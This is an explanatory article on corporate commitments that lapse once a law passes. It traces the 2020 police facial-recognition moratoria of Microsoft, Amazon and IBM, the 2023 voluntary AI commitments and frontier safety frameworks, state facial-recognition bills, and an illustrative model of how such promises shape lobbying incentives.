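# Company commitments that end when a law passes, and the incentive to shape that law

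## What is a commitment that ends when a law passes?

Technology companies sometimes promise to stop selling a product, or to follow certain safety practices, until a future law is in place. On June 11, 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd by a police officer, Microsoft's president Brad Smith announced that the company would sell no facial-recognition software to US police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" (Vanian, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, 2020). In July 2023, seven AI developers agreed to a list of safety practices with the Biden administration. According to the list, which appears in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intend to keep to these practices "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

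The promise's end condition is the event that releases the company, here the passing of a national law or the arrival of regulations. To understand such a promise, a reader has to find four things in its wording: what the company gives up, what ends the promise, who decides that it has ended, and what happens if no law ever passes.

### The parts of the promise

Smith said at the same event that Microsoft did not supply facial recognition to any US police department at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police*. The promise therefore cost the company only possible future sales.

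The AI developers took on eight commitments, including red-teaming (having people attack a model to find out how it fails), guarding unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and labeling AI-made images and sound. Where a commitment concerned particular models, it covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the others already on the market. In a second round that September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the threshold to each signer's own most advanced model, which brought in more future models from companies behind the leaders.

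Smith's condition for ending the promise has two tests. The law must be national, so a state statute would not free Microsoft to sell. It must also be "grounded in human rights", which is a vague test of the law's quality. The White House clause has no such test. It requires the regulations to cover substantially the same issues, but doesn't specify how strict they must be or which country must issue them. The choice of country mattered in July 2023. The law firm Morrison Foerster observed in *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* that the European Union was then negotiating its AI Act and that China had just released rules on generative AI, while US legislators were still gathering information. The firm took the clause to be about federal regulators, which is the natural reading, although the clause does not contain the word "federal".

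Neither promise specifies who decides whether its condition has been met, so in practice the company decides. Microsoft's lawyers would read a new statute and judge whether it was grounded in human rights. Under the 2023 clause, whose operative verb is "intend", the seven companies could each interpret the same regulation differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* notes that the announcement contains no terms on enforcement or compliance.

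If Congress passes no law, Microsoft's promise and the 2023 commitments stay in force, on their wording. The day before Smith spoke, Amazon announced that police could not use Rekognition, its facial-recognition service, for one year. It hoped the year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules", as it wrote in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, but the ban was set to end after a year whether or not Congress had acted. The technology blog Techdirt quickly warned, in *Amazon Senses US Isn't Currently Receptive To Its Cop Tech* (2020), that Congress might get nothing done in that time, and that Amazon could then reopen Rekognition to the police with no meaningful changes.

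### Three kinds of promise

Microsoft and Amazon both announced a sales moratorium, a temporary promise to stop selling a product to some or all customers. IBM, unlike them, left the facial-recognition market that same week, so it had no sales to resume when a law passed.

Under an interim code, by contrast, the company keeps selling but accepts a set of voluntary practices until binding rules on the same matters arrive. The 2023 commitments are the standard case, and the White House described them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. A voluntary code need not be interim, though. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six companies, among them Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight for the most capable AI models. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'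 Safety Accord*, the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but the signers committed to them regardless. So, unlike the 2023 commitments, the accord is not set to end when binding rules arrive.

Some commitments are hybrids. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, outlined principles for a law on frontier AI. It described several things Anthropic was already doing as first steps towards following those principles voluntarily. Anthropic had therefore started on an interim code for a law that it was itself proposing.

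If-then commitments come from frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. A comment under the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong quotes an early definition: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or further development if it needs time to prepare them. X might be the ability to seriously help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Y would then include filters that block such requests and security strong enough to prevent theft of the model. Twenty companies made a promise of this form at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk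 below them.

Companies usually write their if-then commitments into a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Several frameworks also contain a competitor clause, under which a company may relax a promise or must keep it depending on what rival developers do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives two examples. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the total risk would be small. Meta set a threshold that a model crosses only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so Meta's model could stay below the threshold if a rival's model already enabled the same scenario.

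An if-then commitment with a competitor clause usually has no clause that ends it when a law passes. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) treats legal duties as something the company must meet alongside its framework, and leaves requirements that differ from the framework or go further to separate documents.

These commitments also depend on regulation because the people who designed them expected it to bind rivals too. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of the essay on Anthropic's policy, describes two hopes. Lawmakers would take the companies' voluntary practices as a "floor" for regulation if political will turned out strong, and those practices might be the best anyone could get if it turned out weak.

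It was never as clear what a company was obliged to do in the meantime, while there was no regulation and rivals were pressing ahead. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that the early writing relied on policy action and already allowed for escape clauses. Another replied that it would be "kinda weird" to read a promise to delay as having an unstated exception for when nobody else delays.

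### Why companies and governments want the condition

Part of the case for such commitments is that technology can spread faster than laws are passed. Smith argued at the Brookings Institution in December 2018 that facial recognition was just beginning to spread and would be far harder to control if governments waited some years to consider it (*Facial Recognition*, 2018). He asked them to legislate in 2019. By June 2020, a bill in Microsoft's home state of Washington that borrowed heavily from his proposals had failed twice. Davis Wright Tremaine made a similar argument about AI in 2023, saying that binding rules would take time and that the voluntary commitments would provide some accountability until then. On this argument, the promise substitutes for a missing law, so the company has no reason to continue it once that law exists.

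Microsoft's blog post *Facial recognition technology* (2018) called for regulation and argued that problems would remain if only some firms changed their practices, because governments could keep buying from their rivals. Smith told the Brookings audience that Microsoft had already turned down deals over human-rights concerns. He said that without a "regulatory floor", the market would force companies to choose between acting responsibly and gaining market share.

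He also mentioned, while making a different point, that forty-five companies had entered the latest federal test of facial-recognition algorithms. That figure considerably strengthens his argument, because a police department that Microsoft refused would have had many other vendors to choose from.

Anthropic makes a similar argument about frontier AI, where there are far fewer developers and the feared loss is different. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It calls this a collective action problem, meaning that each party would accept restraint if all did but loses by accepting it alone. The argument is convenient for a company that would rather not pause, so it deserves scrutiny, but that doesn't make it wrong. *Evaluating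 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that some researchers fear that if every company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standard will lower the baseline for all. It also reports the response of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that a fixed threshold could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

The remaining reason is democratic. Microsoft argued in 2018 that it is more sensible for an elected government to regulate companies than for unelected companies to regulate an elected government. A vendor that refuses to sell to the police is deciding what the police may use, though no voter gave it that power. This argument is strongest when the customer is the state. It is weaker when the promise is about how a company tests its own products, because the company is governing only itself.

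Some people think such a promise should not end at all. Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), welcomed the 2020 announcements and then urged the companies to help "forever shut the door" on over-policing and the surveillance technology that goes with it. Someone who thinks that police should not have facial recognition would still object after a law permitted it, and would see the day that law passed as the worst time for the promise to end.

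### The worry

All three reasons rest on the assumption that the law will do what the promise did. But companies help shape laws, and a company whose commitment ends when a law passes has a stake in what that law requires. If a mild law would release it just as surely as a strict one, it may prefer the mild one. A company that fears its rivals, however, may want a law strict enough to restrain them.

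Cagle raised a version of the worry on the day of Microsoft's announcement. He asked the company to halt its efforts to pass state laws that would "legitimize and expand" police use of facial recognition, and Vanian notes that the ACLU was already fighting a California bill that Microsoft supported. Cagle was alleging that the company tried to weaken a law, which is a separate claim from saying that it had a motive to or that it succeeded. The 2020 promise cannot have been the original motive for the attempt, because Smith had already been pressing lawmakers for two years.

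Five terms come up constantly in arguments about all this.

- Self-regulation means that an industry writes and polices its own rules. The accord of September 2026 is an example, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, boiled part of it down to two words: "police yourselves".
- Lobbying is the attempt to influence what legislators or officials decide. In 2026 Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill of its own. The draft leaked, safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company said it would revise it, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported.
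- Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry by that industry's influence. An agency that let facial-recognition vendors choose the accuracy tests for their own products, and so ended up with tests that no product failed, would be a captured one.
- Forestalling a law means adopting voluntary measures so that legislators see less need for binding ones. Morrison Foerster thought the 2023 commitments might have this effect, with Congress in less of a hurry if companies were falling in line on their own.
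- Federal preemption is the displacement of US state laws by a federal law on the same subject. If Congress allowed police to run face searches with a warrant, and barred states from setting stricter rules, a state's outright ban would fall.

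## What became of the 2020 promises not to sell facial recognition to police?

In June 2020, Microsoft and Amazon said they were waiting for a national law on police use of facial recognition, but Congress has not passed one. Amazon kept its one-year moratorium on sales in place after the year ended. Microsoft was still barring US police departments from using its facial recognition in May 2024, when it wrote the ban into the terms of a newer AI product. IBM set no end condition because it said it was leaving the business, but in 2023 it signed a contract for a system that will match faces for the British police.

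No company has used an end condition to get out of its promise. But the companies' interpretations of terms like "police" and "general purpose" have changed what the promises cover.

### What each company gave up

IBM was the first company to act. On June 8, 2020, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software and opposed its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). Peters (2020), in *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology*, reported that the company would also stop developing and researching the technology. Krishna called for a "national dialogue" on whether and how police should use it (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *IBM will no longer develop facial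 recognition technology*, 2020). He named no law or date that would lead IBM to return to the business.

Amazon followed two days later with a one-year moratorium on "police use" of its facial recognition. Its two-paragraph statement did not define "police" or "use." Amazon made exceptions for Thorn, the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children and Marinus Analytics, which could keep using Rekognition to find missing children and trafficking victims. The statement did not mention federal agencies.

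Axios' *Amazon to halt police use of its facial recognition technology* (2020) reports that two civil liberties groups criticized Amazon's pause. Nicole Ozer of the ACLU said the threat to civil rights would "not disappear in a year" and called for a blanket moratorium until the dangers were dealt with. Fight for the Future called the pause "nothing more than a public relations stunt".

Microsoft's June 11 promise covered "police departments in the United States". Biometric Update's *Microsoft joins the crowd in declining to sell facial biometrics* pointed out that this wording seemed to leave the company free to serve federal agencies. The promise also left out police forces abroad.

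Amazon had more to lose than Microsoft, which had no US police customers. Before the moratorium, Amazon's cloud business listed the Washington County sheriff's office as a customer, and police in Orlando, Florida, were testing Rekognition for the second time, according to Biometric Update's *FBI trialing Amazon facial biometrics for video processing*. But one listed sheriff's office is a small customer for a company of Amazon's size.

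Microsoft's record before 2020 suggests that its promise was more than a gesture about sales it would never have made. ACLU's *California Senate Votes to Block Face Recognition on Police Body Cameras* recounts that the company had refused, on human-rights grounds, to let a California law enforcement agency use its software with body cameras. In December 2018, Microsoft also published six principles, one of which ruled out deploying the technology in surveillance that the company believed would put democratic freedoms at risk (Microsoft, 2018). But Microsoft judged each case itself under that principle, and it expected to revise the principles as it learned. The 2020 promise replaced some of that discretion with a flat rule.

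### Amazon's year became "until further notice"

On May 18, 2021, about three weeks before its one-year moratorium was due to end, Amazon extended it "until further notice" and did not elaborate, according to the AFP report in Courthouse News, *Amazon to Extend Ban on Police Use of Face Recognition Tech*. The year was meant to give Congress time to pass rules. Congress had not passed them, and Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium* said it did not appear close to doing so.

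Amazon could have resumed police sales in June 2021 without breaking its promise, but it extended the ban instead. That is evidence against the suspicion that it chose a one-year limit so it could quietly resume sales once the protests had faded. Its reasons for the extension are less clear. ACLU (2021) attributed the original ban to more than two years of its own campaigning, in which nearly a hundred organizations had taken part, and activists had started a new push the week before the extension. Amazon may have been waiting for Congress, or it may have concluded that returning to police sales would harm its reputation more than the revenue was worth.

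The extension also removed the ban's remaining link to legislation. Because the ban lasts "until further notice", Amazon can end it whether or not Congress has acted. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future objected to this dependence on "the whims of corporations like Amazon".

Meanwhile, Amazon's ban had become narrower than the one it announced. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of Amazon's terms of service. The copy from June 24, 2020, two weeks after the announcement, did not mention the moratorium. By June 26, the terms limited the moratorium to police use of Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and exempted searches for missing persons. The moratorium therefore allowed police to use Rekognition to find weapons in a video, or to compare faces outside criminal investigations.

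The terms also require law enforcement agencies that use Rekognition in criminal investigations to publicly disclose how they use facial recognition. That requirement would apply to very little if the moratorium covered every such agency.

In January 2024, the Justice Department's public list of its AI projects showed that the FBI was starting to use Amazon's Rekognition, in what it called Project Tyr, which raised the question of which agencies Amazon's moratorium covered. FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the entry did not mention facial recognition. The FBI planned to adapt the tool to detect nudity, weapons and explosives, along with what the entry called "other identifying information". Amazon replied that its moratorium covered police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, and that "to suggest we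 have relaxed this moratorium is false".

The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York civil rights group, accused Amazon of breaking its promise, treating any sale of Rekognition to the FBI as a breach. The evidence does not establish a breach, because Rekognition customers need different permissions to detect faces and objects, according to Computer Weekly. The FBI could in principle have bought object detection without face detection, and would have had good reason to. After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, agents worked around the clock for three weeks reviewing footage of the gunman's movements, and an FBI official estimated that Rekognition could have processed the same video in a day.

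Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium covered federal agencies and whether it had blocked the FBI from the face functions, but Amazon replied without answering either question. Most people who read in 2020 that Amazon had stopped "police use" of its facial recognition probably assumed that this included the FBI. Caitlin Seeley George of Fight for the Future told FedScoop that companies like Amazon "can decide the barriers of what their word means", and she was right in this case, regardless of how the FBI was using the software.

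### Microsoft extended its ban to a new product

When asked in 2023 about its ban on selling facial recognition to police, Microsoft pointed to a policy on its website that prohibited use of its face service "by or for state or local police in the US". The policy left out federal agencies, which confirmed the earlier reading of the promise.

In May 2024 Microsoft put similar language into the code of conduct for its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's language models. The terms barred facial recognition by or for US police departments. They also barred police anywhere in the world from using the service to identify people in real time with mobile cameras, according to Quartz. The service did not exist in 2020, so Microsoft could have argued that its promise didn't cover it.

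The change was smaller than the headlines suggested, because for US police departments the new clause mostly restated an existing prohibition. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* notes that an earlier version of the same terms had forbidden all users, including US police, from identifying people by their faces.

### IBM came back through the words "general purpose"

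IBM was working with police data again within months. In August 2020 it took on a £7 million contract with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to supply an interface through which police could search several databases at once. IBM was supplying access to face matching but not the matching itself. Officers would be able to look for matches with the Police National Database's biometric algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*.

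The larger contract came in June 2023. The UK Home Office's award notice, *Home Office Biometrics Matcher Platform and associated Services* (2023), sets out five stages. The first two cover fingerprint matching. In the third, IBM adds a face-matching algorithm to the platform for immigration purposes, which the notice calls an "enabler" for facial matching by law enforcement. The fourth moves passport and other collections onto the platform. The fifth is "facial matching for law enforcement use-case". The Home Office first valued the contract at £65.7 million and later corrected the figure to £54.7 million. The initial term is five years, with options for three more, so the work is due to continue into 2028.

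When Wilding questioned IBM for *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, spokesman Imtiaz Mufti said that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition and that the platform was not a tool of mass surveillance. He said it compares a suspect's photograph or fingerprints with a database and cannot take in video, which a system would typically need to pick faces out of a crowd.

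Checking one photograph against a file of earlier arrests is different from scanning everyone in a shopping street, but IBM did not make that distinction in 2020. In September of that year, Wilding recalls, the company singled out "one-to-many" matching, in which software compares one face with a whole database, as the kind of facial recognition most open to abuses such as mass surveillance and racial profiling. The Home Office platform does one-to-many matching. Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, argued that no such use is compatible with human rights law and that IBM should keep to its earlier statements.

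Krishna's letter had left room for this contract, because "general purpose" can describe a product that any buyer can use for anything, which a system built for one ministry is not. A reader of the 2020 headlines would have had no reason to think the phrase mattered so much. The statement to The Verge that IBM would stop developing the technology is much harder to reconcile with a contract to deliver it. IBM's web page with the letter had also disappeared by then. TechSpot found from archived copies that the company seems to have taken it down in early 2022, more than a year before the contract, for unclear reasons.

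IBM's promise was the only one of the three with no end condition, and on paper it went furthest. IBM is also the only one of the three companies now known to be building face matching for police. Three companies are too few to generalize from, and IBM's contract is British, while the other two promises concern US police. Still, the case suggests that an end condition is not the only weak point a promise can have.

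### What Congress and the states did

When the companies made their promises, Congress was already considering a bill that could have met their condition. The Democrats' police reform bill of June 2020 would have limited federal officers' use of facial recognition and banned its use with body cameras, according to Michigan Public (2020). The House passed the bill that month and again in March 2021, but it died in the Senate both times. Other members of Congress have proposed moratoriums, without success.

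If that bill had passed, Microsoft would have had to decide whether it counted as the national law Smith had asked for, one "that will govern this technology". The bill's limits applied to federal law enforcement and would have left local police almost untouched, but Microsoft's promise was about police departments, nearly all of which are local.

States and cities did far more. By May 2021 the ACLU listed about twenty places that had stopped their police from using the technology, including San Francisco, Boston, Minneapolis, New Orleans and the states of Virginia and Vermont. Maine restricted it tightly later that year. But Virginia replaced its ban in 2022 with a law that allows police to use facial recognition under conditions, and California's three-year ban on using it with body cameras lapsed at the start of 2023. State and local laws could not release Microsoft from its promise, because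 its condition requires a national law.

### What the companies had lobbied for

Almost everything known about these companies' lobbying on facial recognition dates from before June 2020, so the promises cannot have caused that lobbying. It can still show what kind of law the companies wanted, and so what kind Microsoft would probably have accepted as grounds for selling again.

Microsoft's appeals to lawmakers began in July 2018, when Smith asked Congress to set up a bipartisan commission of experts. His post listed eight questions for lawmakers, including whether police use should be subject to human oversight, whether the software should have to meet a minimum standard of accuracy, and whether shops should have to put up notices. None of the eight was whether police should have the technology at all. That December he wrote that it was time to "move beyond study and discussion". Memex's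 *Microsoft President* (2018) reproduces the passage.

In 2019, in its home state of Washington, the company supported a broad privacy bill that included rules on facial recognition. Its lawyer Julie Brill told legislators that the bill was "a thoughtful approach", according to Biometric Update's *Facial biometrics specifically addressed in proposed Washington State data protection bill*. The bill came back in 2020 and seems to be the one that had failed twice by the time of Smith's promise. A separate bill on government use of facial recognition, SB 6280, passed.

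#### Washington's law

The main sponsor of SB 6280 was Joe Nguyen, a state senator who also worked for Microsoft. This was a plain conflict of interest, but it does not prove that the company wrote the bill, since many of Washington's part-time legislators have other jobs and nine other senators co-sponsored it. Input's *A Microsoft employee penned Washington's sketchy facial recognition law* criticized Smith for mentioning Nguyen's job only late in a blog post praising the law.

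The two people who spoke in favor of the bill at the Senate hearing were Nguyen and Ryan Harkins of Microsoft. The ACLU of Washington, the state's association of sheriffs and police chiefs, and the equipment maker Motorola Solutions spoke against it, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020).

The legislature also had a much stricter bill before it. HB 2856, sponsored by Representative Debra Entenman, would have stopped state and local agencies from using facial recognition until July 2023 while a task force studied it. Nine members of a House committee recommended that it pass. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 2856* (2020) lists opposing witnesses from the police association, Motorola, the body-camera maker Axon and a business group, but none from Microsoft.

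The House did not pass the moratorium, but it made SB 6280 considerably tougher and passed it by 63 votes to 33. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020) describes the House version. The Senate refused the changes, and negotiators from the two chambers agreed on the text that is now in Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 43.386 RCW Facial Recognition*. The table compares the three versions.

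| | Moratorium bill | House version of SB 6280 | SB 6280 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New use by public agencies | None until July 2023 | Only after a council or similar body approves | After the agency files a notice and publishes a report |
| Agencies already using it | Must stop | Must suspend use until they comply | Need no report until they renew or extend the contract |
| When police need a warrant | Does not arise | For any surveillance, with exceptions such as emergencies | For tracking people or identifying them live, with exceptions such as emergencies |
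| Private businesses | No use in places open to the public until July 2023 | Notice, consent and testing | No rules |
| Can an injured person sue? | Yes | Yes | The law gives no such right |

The enacted law also requires an agency to hold three community meetings before it finishes its report, and to have trained staff review decisions that seriously affect someone, such as a refusal of housing. Vendors must let independent testers check their software for bias. If the tests find a material and unfair difference between groups, the vendor must draw up a plan to reduce it within ninety days. Police may not treat a face match as the sole basis for probable cause, the level of suspicion an arrest requires, and they must tell defendants before trial that they used the technology.

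The warrant requirement in Washington's law covers only tracking and live identification, so an officer can run a still from a security camera against a database of arrest photographs without a warrant. Washington Senate Democrats' *Governor signs facial recognition regulations into law* (2020) overstated the law's limits by presenting it as allowing use only to gather evidence of serious crimes under a search warrant.

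The ACLU of Washington had wanted the moratorium, and it thought SB 6280 permitted agencies to use facial recognition while appearing to restrain them. It objected that nobody has to approve an agency's report, that agencies face no consequences for ignoring the law, and that they can use face matching to deny people housing or health care as long as a person reviews the decision. Governor Jay Inslee then vetoed the task force, which would have given community groups a seat. The law's text supports the objection about enforcement, but some of the group's other criticism is overstated. The group argued that agencies could surveil whole crowds in stadiums "without any restrictions", yet the law requires a warrant to identify people live.

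Nguyen answered that police were already using the technology with no rules, and that the law would bring "regulatory checks and balances". Entenman came to a similar view, calling the final text "a sensible compromise" with adequate guardrails, according to Washington State House Democrats' *House and Senate reach agreement on facial recognition rules*. Her support is better evidence for the law than anything Microsoft wrote about it, because she had sponsored the moratorium. The police association's opposition is also some evidence for the law, since the association objected that the bill would hinder officers.

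Microsoft got a law it liked, but the public record is not enough to measure its influence on the result. It backed the bill that regulated police use when others were asking for a halt, and the ACLU says it strongly supported the first and mildest version. This was an attempt to get a permissive law instead of a ban. The final law was weaker than the version the House had passed, but no public document shows that Microsoft asked the negotiators to remove the right to sue or the requirement for approval by elected councils, and the police had their own reasons to want some of the House's changes gone. The final law was also stricter than the Senate's original in places, such as the rule against relying on a match alone, which came from the House.

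Smith's reaction to the Washington law is more relevant to the promise he made ten weeks later. He called the law "an early and important model" for others, according to Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law*. If Congress had copied it, Microsoft would very likely have judged the result "grounded in human rights" and resumed selling to police, while the ACLU would have seen a weak law that allowed those sales.

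Microsoft's promise was stricter than SB 6280, the Washington State law the company had supported. Police there have been able to use facial recognition under that law since July 2021, but they cannot buy it from Microsoft.

#### California's bill and Amazon's draft

California considered a similar bill, AB 2261, in the same months, covering businesses as well as government. Shops would have needed consent before enrolling a customer's face. Police would have needed a warrant to use the technology for ongoing surveillance, except in an emergency. Only the state's attorney general could have enforced the bill. When it reached committee in May 2020, Microsoft was the only registered supporter. More than forty organizations had registered opposition, most of them civil rights groups, but also the state sheriffs' association. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's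 *AB 2261* (2020) lists all the registered supporters and opponents.

As introduced, the bill would have overridden local rules on facial recognition, including the bans on police use in San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley. It would have lowered protection in those three cities while raising it in the many places that had no rules. The bill's author, Assemblymember Ed Chau, agreed to remove that clause and to raise the level of suspicion needed before anyone could enroll a face without consent. The committee's staff concluded that he had "struck a difficult balance", but Chau chaired the committee, so their praise deserves a little less weight.

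The opponents thought the amended bill would still give companies and governments "a green light". StateScoop reported that Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote that the bill's "weak minimum standards" would let them "pay lip service to privacy". Microsoft answered that rules were needed to allow the technology's benefits while addressing its risks to privacy and free expression. Another committee shelved the bill on June 3, according to ACLU of Northern California's *Prevent Expansion Of Facial Recognition Tech (Oppose AB 2261)* (2020). Smith made his promise on June 11. The ACLU's Matt Cagle urged Microsoft that day to drop its state bills, but this one had already stalled.

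Here again, civil liberties groups considered a proposed law too weak. The bill failed, so it did not change what California's police could do.

There is less public evidence of Amazon's efforts to shape the law. Early in 2019 it published guidelines for responsible use, and it suggested "minor adjustments" to the facial-recognition part of Washington's privacy bill, as the bill's sponsor, Reuven Carlyle, recalled in Biometric Update's *Duelling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate*. That September its founder, Jeff Bezos, told reporters that the company's policy staff were drafting facial-recognition rules to offer to lawmakers. Large companies often want to write the first draft of their own regulation, and this is an attempt to shape the law whether or not the draft is weak. By June 2020 Amazon had changed its tone and said it stood ready to help Congress "if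 requested", a phrase it used again in January 2024.

Smith was more direct about what he wanted. On the day of his promise, he said his "No. 1 point" was the need to use the moment to pursue "a strong national law". The promise gave Microsoft a new argument to make to Congress. A company in that position could gain more from a strict law or a mild one, depending on what each would cost it.

### Meta and Axon

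Two other companies held back from facial recognition in these years without making any promise about a future law.

Meta closed Facebook's face recognition system in November 2021 and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. It said that regulators had not yet settled on clear rules, and that limiting the technology to a few uses was appropriate in the meantime. Unlike a sales moratorium with an end condition, the announcement did not commit Meta to stay out until the rules arrived. An existing Illinois law may have influenced the decision more than the lack of rules elsewhere. It lets people sue companies that collect their face data without consent, and earlier in 2021 a judge had approved a $650 million settlement of such a case against Facebook. Washington's legislators had removed a right to sue from SB 6280 the year before.

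In October 2024 Meta began testing facial recognition again, to catch scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces and to help people get back into locked accounts. These uses are narrow and much easier to defend than its earlier practice of suggesting names for people in users' photographs. But no national law had passed in the meantime, and the company decided on its own when the rules were clear enough.

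Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras in the United States, announced in June 2019 that it would not put facial recognition on them for the foreseeable future, following the advice of an ethics board it had set up. But earlier that year it had opposed Washington's privacy bill, telling lawmakers that the bill could block its new technology. In early 2020 its representative testified against Entenman's moratorium, which would have stopped the state's police from using facial recognition.

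At least part of that has a more innocent explanation. One objection at the hearing was that the moratorium would stop police from using software to blur the faces of children and crime victims before releasing a video. The committee resolved this objection by adding an exemption for blurring.

Axon's promise, made for the foreseeable future, lasted about six years. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare the faces of people nearby with a watch list. Axon described the trial as early field research rather than a product launch.

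## When does such a promise reward a company for a weak law?

A company that has promised not to sell until a law passes earns nothing from that market while it waits, so it has a reason to want a law. Whether the promise also gives it a new reason to want a weak law depends mostly on whether a weak law would pass sooner than a strong one. An example with invented numbers helps show why.

### An invented example

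Suppose a company could sell facial recognition to police for the next ten years. With no law, the sales would bring in 100 units of currency a year. A weak law would add some paperwork and reduce that income to 90, while a strong law would rule out many uses and reduce it to 40. The company values income the same whenever it arrives.

If the company has promised to stay out until a law passes, it earns 0 until then, and either law releases it from the promise. If the weak law passes after two years, the company sells for the remaining eight and earns 8 × 90 = 720. Without the promise, it would also have sold during the first two years, for a total of 920.

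| What happens | Total with the promise | Total without it |
|---|---|---|
| No law in ten years | 0 | 1,000 |
| Weak law after two years | 720 | 920 |
| Weak law after five years | 450 | 950 |
| Strong law after two years | 320 | 520 |
| Strong law after five years | 200 | 700 |

In every row the promise costs the company 100 for each year it waits.

### The company starts to want a law

Without the promise, the company does best with no law, so it opposes both the weak law and the strong one. The promise makes having no law the worst outcome, so the company would rather have some law, even a strong one that takes five years.

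Political economists know this effect from votes on public budgets. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analyzed referendums in which officials who want the largest possible budget put a single proposal to voters. If voters reject it, a fallback budget set by law applies. The worse that fallback is for voters, the more spending they will approve, because they can choose only between the proposal and the fallback.

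School districts in Oregon worked much like this. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) report in *If at First You Don't Succeed* that the fallback in many districts was too low to run the schools, and that a failed vote sometimes closed schools for months. From 1987 through 1990, the state guaranteed each district at least its previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this guarantee sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

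A company that promises to stay out until a law passes is worse off if none does, so it will accept a strong law that it would otherwise have fought. This helps legislators who want to pass one. The comparison with Oregon's budget votes is loose, though, because voters there could only say yes or no, while a company can ask for amendments or hold out for a milder bill next year. Even in Oregon, voters in 42 of the 111 districts that Ladha and colleagues studied rejected the first budget offered in 1971.

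Whoever writes the bill also has leverage. If the company writes it, legislators who can't tolerate having no rules may accept a mild draft because they think nothing else will pass. Joe Nguyen defended Washington's law in 2020 partly by pointing out that police were already using the technology with no rules.

### Why delay makes the difference

If either law would pass after two years, the weak law is worth 400 more than the strong one, both to a company that made the promise (720 against 320) and to one that didn't (920 against 520). The promise costs the company 200 whichever law passes, so it doesn't increase the company's incentive to seek the weak law. The company might lobby hard for the weak law, but so would a competitor that had promised nothing and expected some law to pass.

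Now suppose the weak law would pass after two years and the strong one only after five. The gap in favor of the weak law is 520 with the promise (720 against 200) and 220 without it (920 against 700). The promise widens the gap by 300, the value of the three extra years of sales the company would lose by waiting for the strong law. In general, if the weak law takes *w* years and the strong law takes *s* years, the promise adds 100 × (*s* − *w*) to the gap.

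A company that has promised nothing earns an extra 10 for each year that Congress delays the weak law, and an extra 60 for each year that Congress delays the strong law. A company that has made the promise instead loses 90 from a year's delay of the weak law, and 40 from a year's delay of the strong law.

By the same arithmetic, the promise can also reduce or reverse a company's preference for the weak law. Suppose the strong law would pass after two years and the weak one after five. The company would then prefer the weak law by 130 with the promise (450 against 320) and by 430 without it (950 against 520). If the weak law took seven years, the company would prefer the strong law with the promise, by 320 to 270, but would still prefer the weak law by 450 without it.

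Weak laws probably pass sooner in most cases, since the industry has less reason to fight them. In 2020, Washington State passed a bill regulating police use of facial recognition, but not a proposed moratorium. But California's AB 2261 did not pass, and both civil liberties groups and sheriffs opposed it. A mild bill can lose the support of people who want a strict one without winning over those who want no law. And after a scandal, legislators may be willing to vote only for a strict bill.

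Waits of two to five years are plausible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in June 2026 that Congress can take several years to act, and it has gone more than six years without passing the law Microsoft asked for.

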